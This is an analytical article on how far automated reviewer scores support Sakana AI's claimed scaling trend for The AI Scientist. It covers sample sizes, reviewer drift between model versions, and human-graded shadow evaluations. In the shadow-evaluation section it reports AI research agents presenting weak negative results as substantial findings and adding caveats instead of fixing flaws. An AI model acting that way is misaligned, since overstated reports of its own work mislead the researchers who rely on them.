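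The Vector Institute, a partner of Lu and colleagues, calls release date "a good proxy" for a model's capability, but the team's own results include a large exception. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its papers on diffusion models averaged 1.3 in the 2026 scoring, compared with 2.97 for Claude's. Llama's papers also scored lowest in the other two research areas. The release-date chart covers only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it omits Llama and DeepSeek Coder, whose papers the team also scored. Adding Llama would probably weaken the fit.

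Plotting scores by release date also groups large models with small, cheap ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Plotting scores against each model's results on an established benchmark would separate capability from age.

In AI research, a scaling law is usually a formula linking performance to something developers can increase, such as computing power or training data. Sakana AI calls the result "a clear scaling law", although it links performance to release date instead.

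### More experiments, higher scores

In the second comparison, Lu and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the length of the search. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code and allowed the system 4, 8, 16 or 32 experiments per paper, split equally between the main experiments and the ablation studies. The average score rose from about 3.2 with 4 experiments to about 4.0 with 32.

To isolate the effect of the search, the team saved the main experiments and reused them. For the smaller budgets, the system chose the best of only the first two, four or eight experiments and ran the ablation studies from there. This design is sensible because an easy idea helps every budget equally. But with only three ideas, one lucky experiment late in a search could noticeably raise the average for the largest budget.

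A longer search also makes results look better by chance, because the system picks the best of more attempts. In the earlier example, where every version of a method had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of two would have a measured accuracy of about 81.1% on average, and the best of 16 about 83.5%. A paper from the longer search would report a larger improvement even though the method was no better. The system repeats some experiments with different random starting points, which should reveal some of this exaggeration.

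### Thirty reviews of six papers

The team generated six papers per budget, two for each of three ideas, and ran the Automated Reviewer five times on each paper. The 30 data points for each budget in the chart therefore come from only six papers, and the whole comparison covers 24 papers.

Reviewing the same paper again makes its score more precise. But the comparison is about what other papers the system would write with the same budget, and repeat reviews give no information about that.

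Suppose papers written with the same budget have scores that vary by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation), and repeated reviews of one paper vary by about 0.5. Treating the 30 reviews as 30 separate papers gives the average score a standard error of 0.16, while counting them as six papers gives 0.30. A gain of 0.8 points between two such averages is then 3.6 times its standard error if we count 30 papers, which looks conclusive, but 1.9 times if we count six, just short of the usual standard for significance.

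The two papers that share an idea are probably similar too, which further reduces the effective sample size. But all four budgets used the same ideas, so comparing each idea's scores across budgets would remove some of the noise and be a better test than the published error bars.

### How often an AI reviewer repeats its score

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a repeatability study that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published on 14 October 2026. They collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. However, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for between 91.5% and 100% of papers.

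Requiring ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A reviewer that gave its usual score 19 times out of 20 would pass it for only 60% of papers. Voss is therefore too harsh in considering a reviewer that gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next to have failed at its most basic task.

Other models vary more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models each review ten papers ten times, and the scores for a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. Averaging 30 reviews would reduce even the largest of these deviations to about 0.2 points. Inconsistent reviewing is therefore unlikely to explain the gain from extra experiments, and the small number of papers is a bigger problem.

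Repeatability doesn't make a reviewer accurate either. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, four runs of GPT-6 Astra agreed on the overall grade for 86.5% of submissions, while four runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed for only 57.7%. But GPT-6 Astra failed every submission on the first two requirements combined, so some of its consistency came from failing everything.

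Averaging scores over several runs doesn't correct a reviewer that is too generous or too strict. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini. When a score of 6 was the cut-off for acceptance, the model's verdicts matched the actual outcomes barely more often than chance, however many runs were averaged. Choosing a cut-off that rejected the right share of papers improved agreement about sixfold on a standard measure, even with a single run.

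### The same papers, almost a point lower

Lu and colleagues take the rising scores as a strong sign that later versions of The AI Scientist will be much more capable. That conclusion follows only if the reviewer's scale stays fixed, higher scores mean better science, and the trend continues.

The scale changed between the two versions of the reviewer. In 2024, the papers on diffusion models that The AI Scientist wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.82, with a highest score of 6. In the 2026 results, the average was 2.97 and the highest score was 4.

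These appear to be largely the same papers, since both publications cover the same four models, the same three research areas and 616 ideas. The 2024 preprint reports 290 complete papers and the 2026 supplement reports 269, but the 21 missing papers can't plausibly explain the lower average. Claude had only 51 diffusion ideas, and 37 of the resulting papers are in the 2026 results. Even if the other 14 ideas had all produced papers that scored 6 in 2024, removing them would not quite have lowered the average to 2.97.

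The 2026 reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers lower scores than the 2024 reviewer did, but its decisions on ICLR papers were much more lenient. It may be better at detecting faults in The AI Scientist's papers, or its scores and decisions may follow different standards. Either way, adding a constant to the new scores wouldn't convert them to the old scale.

The change removes most of the support for a prominent claim. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that The AI Scientist could write papers good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, based on their reviewer's scores. The threshold was a score of 6, but none of the 269 papers in the 2026 results scored above 5.

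The highest score in a set is weak evidence because it is the score most likely to have benefited from luck. The *Nature* paper makes the more modest claim that papers by recent models approach borderline quality for a workshop. The team treats a conference score of 4 as roughly the workshop borderline, but acknowledges that no exact conversion exists.

### Other reviewers drift too

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured how much verdicts change when a company updates its model. Twenty models reviewed the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. The review form used a four-point scale, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

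| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

The results were similar on larger random samples, where the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the first and last Opus versions and by 53 between the two Gemini models. The gap remained when the prompt stated that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5 still gave those ratings to 12%.

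Some of the extra strictness may reflect better reviewing. After a neutral rewrite, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked those weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported similar shares of them, 83% and 87%. If newer reviewers find more real faults, scores will fall even when the papers haven't changed. A lab that updated its reviewer and its research system together could miss real progress, or mistake a more generous reviewer for progress.

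Models from the same period also differ in how generously they rate papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four each rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two each gave those ratings to at most 17%. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

Changing the model that does the reviewing affects the ranking of papers less than their absolute scores. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Similar rankings aren't guaranteed, as those by two versions of OpenAI's small Luna model had a correlation of only 0.10.

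None of this directly undermines the release-date chart, because the Automated Reviewer scored all the papers in it. But anyone who wants to add later models would have to either keep using o4-mini, an ageing model that OpenAI could withdraw, or rescore all the old papers with a new reviewer. Scoring a fixed set of reference papers with each new reviewer would at least show how much its scoring had shifted.

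### Do higher scores mean better science?

AI reviewers' scores do carry some information about quality as human reviewers judge it. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and found that a single AI reviewer's scores agreed with human scores as well as another person's did. The builders' two comparisons also point the same way, and better models should be less prone to many of The AI Scientist's known faults, such as broken code and missing citations. The papers very likely improved at least somewhat between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

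It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects better research, because newer models probably also write more fluently, and fluent writing alone can raise AI reviewers' scores. Using several AI reviewers offers limited protection against this. Mueller found that eight of them together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers'.

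Scores can also fail to distinguish between good papers. Guo had the models review papers that had won awards at leading conferences. Of the 20 that GPT-6.1 Sol didn't recognise, it gave 16 a score of 1 or 2, and it ranked award winners no higher than ordinary submissions. This doesn't matter much yet because papers by The AI Scientist score too low, but it would if they approached the standard for conference acceptance.

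Some kinds of progress, such as the share of ideas that become finished papers, can be measured without a reviewer. In the diffusion experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 37 of its 51 ideas into finished papers, while GPT-4o finished 16, partly because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language. Their average scores were close, at 2.97 and 2.81, but these averages leave out the failures and so don't reflect most of the difference between the two models. A finished paper isn't necessarily a good one, but completion rates would be a useful addition to the chart.

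The most direct check would be to have people score the papers in the release-date chart without knowing which model wrote each one. At three reviews per paper, this would take between 117 and 234 reviews. If the human scores rose as steeply as the automated ones, the builders' interpretation would be much better supported.

### Will the trend continue?

Lu and colleagues support their forecast with a 2025 finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling about every seven months. They expect this trend to reduce failures in programming, debugging and keeping a long project consistent. That seems reasonable, since many of The AI Scientist's worst errors were in programming.

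Better models would have to supply most of the improvement needed to reach the conference bar, because running more experiments raises scores slowly. The published gain was about 0.27 points for each doubling of the number of experiments. If that rate continued, raising the average score from 4 to 6 would take seven or eight more doublings, or roughly 5,800 experiments per paper. This is only a rough guide, since there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

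The builders write that the system lacks the judgment to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery, and they don't think scaling up current methods alone will provide it. If conference papers depend heavily on such judgment, scores could rise quickly while models fix basic errors, then slow down well below 6. A straight line fitted to two years of results can't rule out such a slowdown.

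### Grading by the people who know the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, a measure that doesn't depend on an AI reviewer. An AI agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

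In July 2026, they reported results for two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from the data it was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit and full web access.

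| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same problems.

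In this experiment, the agents sought AI reviews of their drafts over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This is evidence that an AI reviewer can recognise weak AI-written research, although the reviews did not come from Sakana AI's system.

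The results don't contradict the builders' trend, because two papers from a single period can't show whether the work is improving. The models are also no longer the newest, as Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 since Opus 4.8. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases and have released the reviews and the agent's work on the now-public paper so that other experts can judge for themselves.

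Shadow evaluations could measure progress with a small change. Agents running on an older and a newer model would work on the same question, and the authors would grade both papers without knowing which was which. Any general dislike of AI-written work would then affect both equally. At $3,000 per attempt, running both models on ten questions would cost up to $60,000, and experts would need days to grade each paper.
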